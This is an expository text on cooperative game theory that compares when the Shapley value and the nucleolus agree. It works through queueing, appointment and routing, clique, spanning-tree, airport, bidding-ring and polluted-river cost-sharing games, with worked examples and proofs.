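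The result extends to sequencing problems, where customers also need different amounts of time. If customer i needs rᵢ periods, placing i ahead of j costs rᵢθⱼ, and placing j ahead of i costs rⱼθᵢ. Serving customers in descending order of θᵢ/rᵢ gives the smaller cost for every pair, so the game is again a sum over pairs. Suppose one customer has a waiting cost of 6 and needs three periods, and another has a waiting cost of 4 and needs one. Serving the first customer first costs 3 × 4 = 12, while serving the second first costs 1 × 6 = 6. The customer with the lower waiting cost should therefore go first, and both rules charge each customer 3.

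### Choosing between the two queueing games

Atay and Trudeau (2024) give one argument for the minimal rule in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*. They consider problems in which one group's actions can limit what others can do, as when someone takes a place in a queue. A coalition's best case is to go first and its worst is to go last, so a reasonable division might charge each coalition at least what it would cost to go first and at most what it would cost to go last.

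The first requirement implies the second. Serving a coalition first and everyone else last is one possible queue for all the customers, so the two groups' costs add up to at least the cost of the cheapest queue. If the coalition pays at least its best-case cost, the others therefore pay at most their worst-case cost.

The minimal transfer rule meets both requirements in every queueing problem, while the maximal rule always meets the second but can fail the first. In our example, customer 3 would lose nothing if they had the server to themselves, yet they gain 3 under the maximal rule. It's hard to see why having other customers in the queue should make someone better off than having no queue.

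Atay and Trudeau's argument depends on customers delaying one another. They also describe a variant in which customers buy the machines they queue on. A coalition can then use idle time on machines that others have bought, so going first becomes its worst case. The core of the resulting worst-case game is sometimes empty.

The argument for the maximal rule is that it charges customers more for being impatient. Suppose customer 1's waiting cost rises from 6 to 10. The minimal charges stay at (2½, 2½, 1), because a customer's charge depends only on their own waiting cost, their place in the queue and the waiting costs of those behind. The maximal charges change from (6, 3, −3) to (10, 1, −5), so customer 1 pays 4 more and each of the others gains 2.

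Maniquet treats this feature of the minimal rule as a virtue, and independence from increases in some agents' impatience is one of the two properties he uses to characterise the rule. The other is equal responsibility. The transfer formula shares responsibility equally in one sense, because the last customer's presence costs everyone ahead the same amount, half of that customer's waiting cost per period.

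Under either rule, some customer would prefer another's place and transfer. Under the minimal rule, customer 3 loses 1 but would gain 1½ − 1 = ½ with customer 2's place and transfer. Under the maximal rule, customer 1 loses 6 but would lose only 6 − 1 = 5 with customer 2's.

### Assumptions between first and last

A coalition might also expect some outsiders to go ahead of it and others to go behind. Kar and colleagues therefore defined a family of generalised queueing games in which the member in k-th place of a coalition of size s expects to wait p(s, k) periods. Here p can be almost any function, but it must increase with k, and it must equal k − 1 for the whole group of n customers, whose queue is known. A single customer must expect to wait between 0 and n − 1 periods.

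They proved that such a game has the PS property, and so guarantees agreement, if and only if

p(s, k) = δ(n − s) + (k − 1)

for some number δ between 0 and 1. Kar and colleagues call these reasonable queueing games. Each fellow member ahead causes a delay of one full period, and each outsider causes a delay of δ periods. Maniquet's game has δ = 0 and Chun's has δ = 1.

To prove that this form is necessary, Kar and colleagues change one customer's waiting cost without changing the order of the queue. A customer's complementary contributions have a constant sum at all waiting costs only if the number of periods multiplying each waiting cost in that sum does not depend on how we divide the other customers. Moving back one place must therefore add exactly one period, and each outsider who joins the coalition must shorten the wait for the coalition's first place by the same amount.

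The formula is linear in δ, so the reasonable queueing games are exactly the mixtures of Maniquet's and Chun's games with weights 1 − δ and δ. The charges in our example are the same mixture:

(2½ + 3½δ, 2½ + ½δ, 1 − 4δ).

If each outsider is equally likely to be ahead of or behind the coalition, then δ = ½ and the charges are (4¼, 2¾, −1). At δ = ¼, customer 3 pays nothing, because the transfer exactly covers the cost of waiting.

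Some plausible assumptions fall outside this class. Suppose every coalition smaller than N expects one outsider to go ahead of it, perhaps because the server has already started on someone. A single customer then expects the same delay from two outsiders as a pair expects from one, so the delay isn't proportional to the number of outsiders. Single customers lose 6, 4 and 1. The pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} lose 14, 8 and 6, as in Chun's game, and all three customers together still lose 6. The Shapley charges are (4⅚, 2⅚, −1⅔), but the prenucleolus charges, calculated with costs written as negative worths, are (4⅓, 2⅓, −⅔).

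### The appointment problem

A similar structure appears when several sponsors share the cost of a traveller's trip. The traveller leaves home, visits the sponsors in a fixed order and returns home. If a sponsor cancels, the traveller goes home after the previous visit and waits there for the next appointment. *Appointment Games in Fixed-Route Traveling Salesman Problems and the Shapley Value* (Yengin, 2009) introduced these games, in which a coalition's cost is the cost of the trip when only its members keep their appointments.

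Suppose there are three sponsors. Travelling between home and sponsors 1, 2 and 3 costs 5, 6 and 4 each way. Going from sponsor 1 to sponsor 2 costs 3, and from sponsor 2 to sponsor 3 costs 4. The full trip costs 5 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 16.

A coalition's cost is the sum of its members' separate round trips, which cost 10, 12 and 8 for sponsors 1, 2 and 3, minus any savings from travelling directly between appointments. If sponsors 1 and 2 both keep their appointments, the traveller goes straight from the first to the second, which costs 3 instead of 5 + 6 and saves 8. Sponsors 2 and 3 similarly save 6 + 4 − 4 = 6. If sponsor 2 cancels, sponsors 1 and 3 save nothing, because the traveller goes home between them. When all three keep their appointments, both savings apply and the cost is 10 + 12 + 8 − 8 − 6 = 16.

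With any number of sponsors, the cost is a sum of round trips minus the savings between neighbours on the route. The game is therefore 2-additive, and its graph is a single chain. The Shapley value and the prenucleolus both charge each sponsor the cost of a separate round trip minus half of the savings with each neighbour:

| | Sponsor 1 | Sponsor 2 | Sponsor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate round trip | 10 | 12 | 8 |
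| Half of the savings | 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 |
| Charge | 6 | 5 | 5 |

This agreement doesn't depend on the travel costs. The nucleolus and the τ-value also agree with the Shapley value under the mild condition that going straight from one sponsor to the next never costs more than going via home. No saving is then negative, so no sponsor pays more than the cost of a separate round trip, as the nucleolus requires. The τ-value again lies halfway between a sponsor's highest possible charge, which is the cost of a separate round trip, and the lowest, which is that cost minus all of the savings with neighbours.

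Yengin showed that the Shapley value is in the core under the same condition, and characterised it in two ways. One uses the requirement that sponsors cannot gain by merging or by splitting into several. If sponsors 1 and 2 merge, their joint trip costs 14, and they get half of the saving of 6 they share with sponsor 3. They therefore pay 14 − 3 = 11, the same as their separate charges of 6 and 5 combined. The other uses the requirement that when two sponsors become connected, their charges change by the same amount. The Shapley value has this property because neighbours split their saving equally.

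### When the traveller skips a sponsor

The rule that the traveller goes home after a cancellation is essential for 2-additivity. In a routing game, the traveller instead goes straight to the next sponsor. Suppose that going from sponsor 1 to sponsor 3 costs 5. If sponsor 2 cancels, the trip costs 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 instead of 18, so sponsors 1 and 3 save 4 as a pair. They save this only when sponsor 2 is absent, since otherwise the traveller never goes directly from 1 to 3. The whole group's dividend must therefore cancel the saving, so the game is no longer 2-additive.

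The pairs now save 8, 4 and 6, which add up to 18, while the whole group still saves 14. By the three-player theorem, the rules disagree:

| If sponsor 2 cancels | Rule | Sponsor 1 | Sponsor 2 | Sponsor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller goes home first | Both | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| The traveller goes straight to sponsor 3 | Shapley value | 5⅓ | 6⅓ | 4⅓ |
| The traveller goes straight to sponsor 3 | Prenucleolus | 5½ | 5½ | 5 |

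Merging can now also reduce what sponsors owe. Sponsors 1 and 2 would owe 11 as a single sponsor, compared with 5⅓ + 6⅓ = 11⅔ separately. Yengin found that, of the results for appointment games, only the characterisation based on connected sponsors extends to routing games.

Yengin also conjectured that there is no efficient way to compute the Shapley value of a routing game. Levinger, Hazon and Azaria (2019) disproved this in *Fair Sharing*, while studying how passengers should split the cost of a shared ride. When a sponsor joins a fixed route, the extra cost depends only on the nearest stops already on the route before and after that sponsor's stop. We can therefore compute the Shapley value by counting how often each pair of stops is the nearest pair over all orders of arrival. For example, sponsors 1 and 3 both arrive before sponsor 2 in a third of the orders, so sponsor 2's charge includes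 −⅓ times the cost of going directly from 1 to 3. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of stops.

This method needs a fixed route. Levinger and colleagues proved that if each group of passengers instead takes its own shortest route, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the Shapley value unless P = NP. In their simulations, the fixed-route value approximated this Shapley value very well when the given route was the shortest one for the full group.

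## Clique games

In an appointment game, each saving belongs to two neighbouring sponsors. The Shapley value and the prenucleolus still agree if larger groups replace the pairs, as long as the groups overlap in a restricted way.

### Groups that share one player

Trudeau and Vidal-Puga (2020), in *Clique games*, studied games in which players belong to groups called cliques. Each clique Q has a rate α_Q of zero or more. The first member of Q to join a coalition adds nothing through Q, and every later member adds α_Q. A coalition's worth is its total from all cliques:

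v(S) = Σ α_Q · max(0, |S ∩ Q| − 1).

A player may belong to several cliques, but the overlaps must meet two conditions:

- Any two cliques share at most one player.
- If two players share no clique, at most one chain of players links them. Neighbours in the chain must share a clique, and players further apart in it must not.

Suppose the cliques are {1,2,3} with rate 1 and {3,4} with rate 2. Players 1 and 4 share no clique, and the only chain between them is 1, 3, 4. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 is not a chain because players 1 and 3 share a clique but are not neighbours in the sequence. The 2017 version of the paper required only that neighbours share a clique. Taken literally, that wording would admit the longer sequence as a chain and exclude this example.

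Appointment games with non-negative savings and market-entry games with one informant per market are clique games in which every clique is a pair.

Each clique by itself is a symmetric game. If it has k members, they earn (k − 1)α_Q together, so the Shapley value gives each of them (1 − 1/k)α_Q. By additivity, a player's Shapley value is the sum of these amounts over the player's cliques:

| Clique | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
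|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3}, rate 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| {3,4}, rate 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 1 |

The two rules agree on this game even though it is not a PS game. Player 1 adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to {2,3,4}, for a sum of 1, but adds 1 to {2} and 1 to {3,4}, for a sum of 2.

Every clique game is convex, because a player in Q earns α_Q on joining a coalition exactly when the coalition already contains another member of Q, and it still contains that member if more players are added. The core is therefore non-empty, and the prenucleolus is also the nucleolus.

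### Why the rules agree

Suppose a coalition contains s of the k members of a clique, with s at least 1. Through that clique they earn (s − 1)α_Q and receive s(1 − 1/k)α_Q, which is more than they earn by α_Q times the fraction of the clique's members left out. A clique that lies wholly inside or wholly outside the coalition makes no difference. Hence

excess of S at the Shapley value = −Σ α_Q · (fraction of Q missing from S), over the cliques that S splits.

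In the example, the excesses are:

| Excess | Coalitions |
|---|---|
| −1/3 | {1,2}, {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} |
| −2/3 | {1}, {2}, {3,4} |
| −1 | {4}, {1,2,3} |
| −4/3 | {1,3}, {2,3}, {1,2,4} |
| −5/3 | {3}, {1,4}, {2,4} |

Weights of ½ balance the first row, and the second and third rows are partitions of the players. Together the three rows determine every payment, because they fix the totals for {1}, {2}, {3,4} and {4}. The first two rows determine how the clique {1,2,3} shares its earnings, with player 4 attached to player 3, and the third row determines how the clique {3,4} shares its earnings.

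The same argument works for any clique game in which the cliques never form a loop. (The chain condition does allow a loop of three pairs, such as {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, but that game is 2-additive, so the rules agree on it anyway.)

*Proof.* We can assume the cliques connect all the players, because joining separate parts with pairs of rate 0 doesn't change any worth. Removing the connections inside a clique Q splits the players into branches, one for each member of Q. For Q = {1,2,3}, the branches are {1}, {2} and {3,4}.

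A coalition that splits only Q is a union of some of Q's branches. All unions of a given number of branches have the same excess, and every player belongs to the same number of these unions, so they form a balanced collection.

Let S be any coalition smaller than N. For each clique Q that S splits, let T_Q be the union of the branches of those members of Q who are in S. T_Q splits only Q and leaves out the same fraction of Q as S does, so the excess of T_Q is at least as large as that of S.

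The number of coalitions T_Q that contain a player, minus 1 if the player is in S, is the same for every player. Two members of a clique P lie in the same branch of every other clique, so T_P is the only one of these coalitions that can contain one of them but not the other. It does so exactly when S also contains only one of them.

For each split clique, we therefore take all the unions with as many branches as T_Q, except T_Q itself, and then add S. This collection covers every player equally often, so it is balanced, and no coalition in it has a smaller excess than S. Every collection in Kohlberg's criterion is a union of balanced collections like this one, so it is balanced too. ∎

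For S = {1,4}, which splits both cliques, T_Q is {1} for the first clique and {4} for the second. The remaining unions are {2} and {3,4} for the first clique and {1,2,3} for the second. These three unions and {1,4} together cover each player exactly twice.

### How far orthogonality explains the result

The prenucleolus is not additive in general, but for clique games we can compute it for each clique separately and add the results. González-Díaz and Sánchez-Rodríguez's orthogonality is one condition under which we can add prenucleoli this way. It is closely related to Shapley's decomposable games, in which we can divide the players into separate sets so that each coalition's worth is the sum of what its parts earn in those sets. Roughly, a convex game is decomposable exactly when it is a sum of orthogonal games.

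Orthogonality applies to cliques that share no members. For example, if clique {1,2,3} has rate 1 and clique {4,5} has rate 2, the nucleolus of the five-player game is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1, 1).

It does not cover the example, because player 3 is active in both cliques. Dividing the four players into separate sets always splits at least one clique and loses some of its earnings.

We can get from the separate cliques to the overlapping ones by merging two players. If players 3 and 4 of the five-player game become a single player, that player's nucleolus payment is 2/3 + 1 = 5/3, the sum of the two earlier payments. Merging does not always preserve payments in this way, but it does here because it joins two parts that had no other connection. A coalition that includes the merged player can then include everyone on the far side of that player without splitting another clique, so the complaints that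 balanced one another before the merger still do.

### Loops and larger overlaps

Merging two players can also turn a row of cliques into a loop. Suppose there are three cliques in a row: {1,2,3} with rate 1, {3,4} with rate 2 and {4,5} with rate 2. Both rules give (2/3, 2/3, 5/3, 2, 1). If players 1 and 5 merge, the last clique becomes {1,4} and the cliques form a loop. Players 2 and 4 share no clique, but two chains now link them, one through player 1 and one through player 3.

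The conditions also exclude two cliques that share two players, such as {1,2,3} and {2,3,4}. The rules disagree in both cases:

| Cliques | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} with rate 1, {3,4} and {1,4} with rate 2 | (5/3, 2/3, 5/3, 2) | (7/4, 1/2, 7/4, 2) |
| {1,2,3} and {2,3,4} with rate 1 | (2/3, 4/3, 4/3, 2/3) | (1/2, 3/2, 3/2, 1/2) |

Before we added the pair {1,4}, the coalitions {1,2}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4} shared the largest excess, −1/3. Adding the pair lowers the excesses of {1,2} and {2,3,4} to −4/3, because each contains only one of players 1 and 4. This leaves {1,3,4} alone with the largest excess. The nucleolus reduces this excess by moving 1/6 from player 2 to players 1 and 3, split equally.

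In the second case, {1,2,3} and {2,3,4} have the largest excess, again −1/3. Players 2 and 3 belong to both coalitions, but players 1 and 4 belong to only one each, so the two coalitions are not balanced. Adding {1} and {4} would balance them, but their excess is lower, at −2/3. The nucleolus therefore gives players 1 and 4 each 1/6 less than the Shapley value does, and players 2 and 3 each 1/6 more.

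The conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. For example, four players in a ring of pairs violate the chain condition, because two chains link each pair of opposite players, but there is still agreement because the game is 2-additive.

### Sharing the cost of a network

The main application is to minimum-cost spanning tree problems, in which agents share the cost of connecting to a common source, either directly or through one another. The three cities from the beginning face this problem. A line costs 50 between cities 1 and 2, 30 between cities 1 and 3, and 20 between cities 2 and 3.

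*Cooperative games for minimum cost spanning tree problems* (Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga, 2020) reviews five ways to turn such a problem into a game. The usual one, which Bird proposed in 1976, assumes that a coalition builds its cheapest network without passing through any outsider's location. We calculated the cities' savings this way. The core of this game is never empty, because it always contains the allocation given by Bird's rule. Under that rule, each agent pays for the first link on its path to the source, so the cities would pay 100, 20 and 30.

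Clique games arise most directly when every link costs either 0 or 1. Suppose four agents each pay 1 to reach the source. The links among agents 1, 2 and 3 and the link between agents 3 and 4 are free, and all other links cost 1. A coalition then pays 1 for each separate piece it forms. Without agent 3, agents 1, 2 and 4 form two pieces, so they pay 2 and save 1. The savings form a clique game with cliques {1,2,3} and {3,4}, both with rate 1. Subtracting each agent's share of the savings from its stand-alone cost of 1 gives the charges (1/3, 1/3, −1/6, 1/2). Agent 3 receives money because agent 4 has no other free link.

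The two rules agree whenever any two agents on a loop of free links also have a free link to each other, a property called cycle-completeness. This is because the savings then form a clique game, apart from fixed amounts for agents with a free link to the source.

Núñez and Vidal-Puga (2022), in *Stable cores in information graph games*, reached the same condition by asking when the core is a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set, meaning that no division in the core dominates another and every division outside it is dominated by one inside. They proved that the core is stable exactly when the graph of free links is cycle-complete, or equivalently when the cost game is concave, which makes the savings game convex. So when links cost only 0 or 1, convexity guarantees that the Shapley value and the nucleolus agree. Convexity doesn't guarantee agreement at other costs, since the two rules disagree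 on the cities' game, which is convex. Agreement also doesn't require convexity. If four agents have free links only around a ring and each pays 1 to reach the source, the savings game is not convex, but by symmetry every agent pays ¼ under both rules.

In 2012, Trudeau proposed making networks cycle-complete by lowering each link's cost to the highest link cost on the cheapest loop through both of its ends. The Shapley value of the modified game, called the cycle-complete solution, always lies in the core of Bird's original game. When links cost 0 or 1, the modified savings form a clique game, so the cycle-complete solution is also the nucleolus of the modified game.

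### The folk rule and a claim that is too broad

Bird also suggested a larger reduction, now called the irreducible form, which lowers each link's cost as far as possible without making the cheapest network for the whole group any cheaper. Each link's new cost is the highest link cost on the path between its two ends in the cheapest tree. In the cities example, every connection to the plant now costs 100, the line between cities 2 and 3 still costs 20, and the other two lines between cities cost 30. The Shapley value of the game defined by these reduced costs is the folk rule, which Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga describe as probably the most studied rule in the field.

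When links cost only 0 or 1, the irreducible form consists of separate cliques. Each clique without a free connection to the source costs 1, which its members share equally under both rules. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga go further and credit Trudeau and Vidal-Puga with showing that the Shapley value and the nucleolus coincide for irreducible cost matrices, without restricting the costs. That cannot be right, as the cities' charges show:

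| Costs | Rule | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shapley value | 35 | 65 | 50 |
| Original | Nucleolus | 43⅓ | 63⅓ | 43⅓ |
| Irreducible | Shapley value (folk rule) | 53⅓ | 48⅓ | 48⅓ |
| Irreducible | Nucleolus | 56⅔ | 46⅔ | 46⅔ |

The review's three-agent example leads to the same conclusion. In its irreducible form, each agent alone pays 12, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} pay 16, 18 and 18, and all three together pay 22. The folk rule charges (7, 7, 8), while the nucleolus charges (6⅔, 6⅔, 8⅔).

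The cause is that two cliques share two players. In the irreducible form, the three cities form a clique with rate 70, and cities 2 and 3 form another inside it with rate 10, because the line between them is 10 cheaper than the others. If every link costs 0 or 1, there is only one level of cheap links, so no clique can sit inside another.

Even where the two rules agree, the choice of game can greatly change what each agent pays. *The optimistic TU game in minimum cost spanning tree problems* (Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga, 2006) gives an example with two agents, for whom the rules always agree. Connecting to the source costs 10 for agent 1 and 100 for agent 2, and the link between them costs 2. In Bird's original game, the agents save 98 by cooperating and split it equally, so agent 1 receives 39 and agent 2 pays 51. Each agent pays 6 in the irreducible form, and also in the optimistic game,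 which assumes that agents outside a coalition are already connected and lets the coalition connect through them.

Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga strongly prefer the second division. It avoids paying agent 1 for being close to the source, but does so by ignoring the 100 that agent 2 would pay alone.

### What the formula saves

Computing the Shapley value or the nucleolus of Bird's original game is NP-hard for general spanning tree problems. For the Shapley value, this holds even when every link costs 0 or 1. *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (2026) therefore develops a randomised approximation for the savings version of the game, whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

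Neither difficulty arises in a clique game. Once we know the cliques and their rates, each player's payment under either rule is a sum with one term for each clique the player belongs to. Ando and Kato showed in 2010 that both rules can also be computed in about n² steps for the irreducible game, even where the rules disagree.

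## Airports, bidding rings and polluted rivers

When one clique lies inside another, the Shapley value and the nucleolus usually disagree, as they did for the cities' irreducible costs. Runways have this nested structure because every airline uses the first stretch, and each later stretch serves a smaller group of airlines with larger aircraft. Yokote and colleagues identified the exact conditions for agreement in airport games and in two other applied problems, collusion at auctions and cleaning a polluted river. The three problems share most of their mathematics, so we can derive all the conditions from the airport case.

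### Sharing the cost of a runway

Suppose airlines 1, 2 and 3 need runways that would cost 2, 6 and 10. A runway that is long enough for one airline also serves every airline with smaller aircraft, so the airport builds only the longest. A coalition's cost in an airport game is therefore the highest cost among its members:

c(S) = max cᵢ, over all players i in S.

Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that a rule already proposed for landing charges gives the Shapley value of this game. The rule divides the runway into stretches and splits the cost of each stretch equally among its users.

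| Stretch | Cost | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, used by all three | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Second, used by airlines 2 and 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Third, used by airline 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total charge | 10 | 2/3 | 8/3 | 20/3 |

This works because, in any order of arrival, whichever user of a stretch arrives first pays for all of it, and each user is equally likely to be first. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, reports that people often suggest the rule unprompted when they first see the problem. The rule is also standard for irrigation ditches, where the ranchers furthest from the headgate use the most ditch.

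The nucleolus depends on how much each coalition saves compared with building its own runway. This saving is the coalition's excess with the sign reversed. If one of the smaller airlines drops out, the others still need the full runway, so they save what that airline pays. The k smallest airlines would need a runway costing c_k, so they save c_k minus their total charges. Every other coalition saves at least as much as one of these.

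We can therefore find the nucleolus by raising all the charges together from zero. When the common charge equals the saving of some group of the smallest airlines, the charges in that group stop rising. In the example, airline 1's charge stops at 1, when its saving is also 1. Airline 2's charge continues to 2½, when airlines 1 and 2 together pay 3½ towards a runway costing 6 and so save 2½. Airline 3 pays the remaining 6½, so the nucleolus is (1, 2½, 6½).

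At a common charge of x, the k smallest airlines save c_k − kx, which equals x when x = c_k/(k + 1). The smallest airline therefore pays

x₁ = min{c₁/2, c₂/3, …, c₍ₙ₋₁₎/n}.

This is the first step of a recursive formula that Thomson attributes to Tayfun Sönmez. To find the next airline's charge, we subtract x₁ from the other airlines' costs and apply the formula to the remaining airlines. The largest airline pays whatever is left.

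### When the charges agree

With three airlines, airline 1 pays c₁/3 under the Shapley value and the smaller of c₁/2 and c₂/3 under the nucleolus. If c₁ is positive, c₁/2 is more than c₁/3, and so is c₂/3 unless c₂ = c₁. The two rules can therefore agree only if the two smaller costs are equal. Dehez and Pacini reached the same condition from their three-player classification.

The argument extends to any number of airlines.

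**Theorem.** In an airport game with positive costs and at least three airlines, the Shapley value and the nucleolus agree if and only if all the costs except possibly the largest are equal.

*Proof.* The Shapley value charges the smallest airline c₁/n. Each term in the formula for the nucleolus has the form c_k/(k + 1), where k is at most n − 1 and c_k is at least c₁. No term is smaller than c₁/n, and a term can equal it only if k = n − 1 and c₍ₙ₋₁₎ = c₁. Agreement therefore requires the n − 1 smaller costs to be equal. Conversely, if they are all equal, the game is the sum of a symmetric game and an additive game that charges the largest airline for its extra length. The rules agree on every such sum. ∎

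An airline with zero cost pays nothing under either rule, so we can leave it out before applying the theorem. Even with such airlines included, then, the rules agree exactly when at most one of the stretches shared by two or more airlines has a positive cost.

When the condition fails, the charges under the two methods can be close or far apart. Suppose 98 small airlines each need a runway costing 2 and two large ones each need a runway costing 10. Each small airline pays 2/100 under the Shapley value and 2/99 under the nucleolus. But if ten airlines need runways costing 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the smallest pays 0.1 under the Shapley value and 0.5 under the nucleolus.

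### Who pays more

In both examples, the smallest airline pays more under the nucleolus than under the Shapley value, as it does whenever the two rules disagree. The k smallest airlines together also never pay less under the nucleolus.

Suppose the k smallest airlines have paid a total of A. Under the Shapley value, the next airline pays (c₍ₖ₊₁₎ − A)/(n − k). Under the nucleolus, it pays the smallest of the amounts (cⱼ − A)/(j − k + 1), where j runs from k + 1 to n − 1. Each of these amounts has a numerator of at least c₍ₖ₊₁₎ − A and a denominator of at most n − k, so for a given A the next airline pays at least as much under the nucleolus. A higher A reduces the next payment by at most half of the increase, so the running total under the nucleolus is never below the running total under the Shapley value.

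The largest airline pays whatever the others do not, so it never pays more under the nucleolus than under the Shapley value. Airlines in the middle may pay more or less. In the three-airline example, airline 2 pays 2⅔ under the Shapley value and 2½ under the nucleolus.

At the Shapley charges, airlines 2 and 3 together pay 9⅓ for a runway that would cost them 10 without airline 1, so they save only ⅔ by including it, while airline 1 saves 1⅓. The nucleolus raises airline 1's charge so that each side saves 1.

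### Bidding rings

In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete with one another in order to keep the price down. *Differential Payments within a Bidder Coalition and the Shapley Value* (Graham, Marshall and Richard, 1990) studies how such rings divide their gains.

Suppose bidders 1, 2 and 3 value an object at 2, 6 and 10, and the seller would accept any price. A coalition that includes bidder 3 wins the auction and pays the highest valuation outside the coalition. Any other coalition loses and earns nothing.

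| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Dividend | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Each dividend is the cost of one of the three stretches of runway, and it belongs to the group of airlines that used that stretch. Splitting each dividend equally within its group gives the Shapley value (2/3, 8/3, 20/3), the same numbers as before.

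The numbers match because the bidding-ring game is the dual of the airport game. In the dual of a game, a coalition S is worth what it adds by joining everyone else, v(N) − v(N − S). For example, airlines 2 and 3 add 10 − 2 = 8 to the cost of a runway for airline 1 alone, and bidders 2 and 3 together earn 8.

If we write the airlines' costs as negative worths, the bidding-ring game is the antidual of the airport game. The Shapley value and the nucleolus both change sign when we move from a game to its antidual, so each gives the bidders the same amounts that it charges the airlines. For the nucleolus, these amounts are (1, 2½, 6½). Oishi's *A General Derivation of Axiomatizations for Allocation Rules* (2019) states that the two games have the same Shapley value and the same nucleolus for any number of players.

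The same condition for agreement therefore applies once the seller's reserve price is subtracted from each valuation. Among bidders whose valuations exceed the reserve price, all the valuations except possibly the highest must be equal. Bidders with valuations of 1, 2 and 2 fail the condition. If we renumber the players, their game is the sum of the unanimity games on {1,2} and {1,2,3}, which we used earlier to show that agreement in two games does not guarantee agreement in their sum.

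Dehez and Pacini treat the airport and bidding games separately and find that, with three players, the smallest airline prefers the Shapley value while the lowest bidder prefers the nucleolus. Duality explains the difference. Player 1, who is the smallest airline in one game and the lowest bidder in the other, is assigned 2/3 under the Shapley value and 1 under the nucleolus in both games, but the airline pays this amount and the bidder receives it.

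### How a ring can produce either division

Bidding rings often divide their gains by holding a second auction among themselves, called a knockout. When members' valuations differ widely, the ring holds a series of knockouts, and some members leave after each one. Graham and colleagues found that the expected payments from these nested knockouts equal the Shapley value in many settings.

*Collusive Behavior of Bidders in English Auctions* (Oishi, 2010) showed that a different series of knockouts produces the nucleolus. In the model, the bidders know how their valuations rank but not each other's exact valuations, and a neutral ring centre collects and distributes the money. The member with the highest valuation wins every knockout and pays the highest valuation among those who are leaving. The centre subtracts the seller's price and any payments to members who left earlier, then divides the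 rest equally among the participants.

The two series differ in who takes part:

| | Everyone still in the ring takes part | Only the winner and the leavers take part |
|---|---|---|
| First knockout, price 2 | 2/3 = ⅔ to bidder 1 | 2/2 = 1 to bidder 1 |
| Second knockout, price 6 | (6 − ⅔)/2 = 2⅔ to bidder 2 | (6 − 1)/2 = 2½ to bidder 2 |
| Bidder 3's gain | 10 − 6 + 2⅔ = 6⅔ | 10 − 6 + 2½ = 6½ |
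| Result | Shapley value | Nucleolus |

Members leave one at a time for the Shapley value, but several may leave together for the nucleolus, where the number leaving at each knockout is whichever makes each leaver's payment smallest. Every series in Oishi's model produces a division in the core.

Oishi gives an example with seven buyers who value an object at 10, 11, 14, 15, 21, 25 and 30, with a reserve price of 5:

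| Valuation | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 21 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 1.73 | 3.73 | 5.73 | 10.73 |

Five of the seven buyers do better under the nucleolus, but Oishi suggests that a ring aiming at egalitarianism would choose the series that yields the Shapley value. That is true only if egalitarianism means that any two members gain equally from each other's presence. If it means more equal payments, the ring should choose the nucleolus, because it always gives the k lowest bidders together at least as much as the Shapley value does.

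### Cleaning a polluted river

Ni and Wang (2007) studied a river that flows through several regions, each containing one segment. An agency sets the cost of cleaning each segment, and the regions must share the total. Ni and Wang proposed two rules, which *Sharing the cost of cleaning up a polluted river* (Li, Xu and van den Brink, 2021) calls Local Responsibility Sharing and Upstream Equal Sharing. Under the first, each region pays for its own segment. Under the second, a region and all regions upstream of it split the cost of its segment equally, since the waste could have come from any of them.

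Each rule corresponds to a game. If responsibility is local, a coalition's cost is the total for its own segments. This game is additive, so the Shapley value and the nucleolus both give local sharing. If responsibility extends upstream, a coalition must pay for every segment from its most upstream member down to the mouth of the river. A segment's cost then falls on any coalition that contains the segment's region or one upstream of it, and the Shapley value splits that cost equally among the segment's region and all those upstream, as upstream sharing requires.

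The upstream game is an airport game with the order reversed. The region furthest upstream corresponds to the largest airline, because its responsibility covers the whole river. Suppose the segments of regions 1, 2 and 3, from upstream to downstream, cost 4, 4 and 2 to clean. Region 3 is responsible for 2, region 2 for 4 + 2 = 6 and region 1 for all 10, the same costs as in the runway example.

| Responsibility | Rule | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
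|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Both | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Upstream | Shapley value | 6⅔ | 2⅔ | ⅔ |
| Upstream | Nucleolus | 6½ | 2½ | 1 |

In the upstream game, every segment except the first corresponds to a stretch of runway with at least two users. The Shapley value and the nucleolus therefore agree exactly when at most one segment downstream of the first costs anything to clean. For example, if the costs were 4, 0 and 6, the regions would pay 6, 2 and 2 under both rules.

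Upstream responsibility fits this case poorly, because waste travelling from region 1 to region 3 has to pass through segment 2 and would normally leave some pollution there. A clean segment 2 therefore suggests that region 3 caused its own pollution, yet both rules charge it only a third of the cost. *Sharing the costs of cleaning a river* develops this kind of inference to show that, when nobody knows how much waste moves downstream, the cleaning costs can be used to set limits on each region's responsibility. It then proposes a rule that respects those limits.

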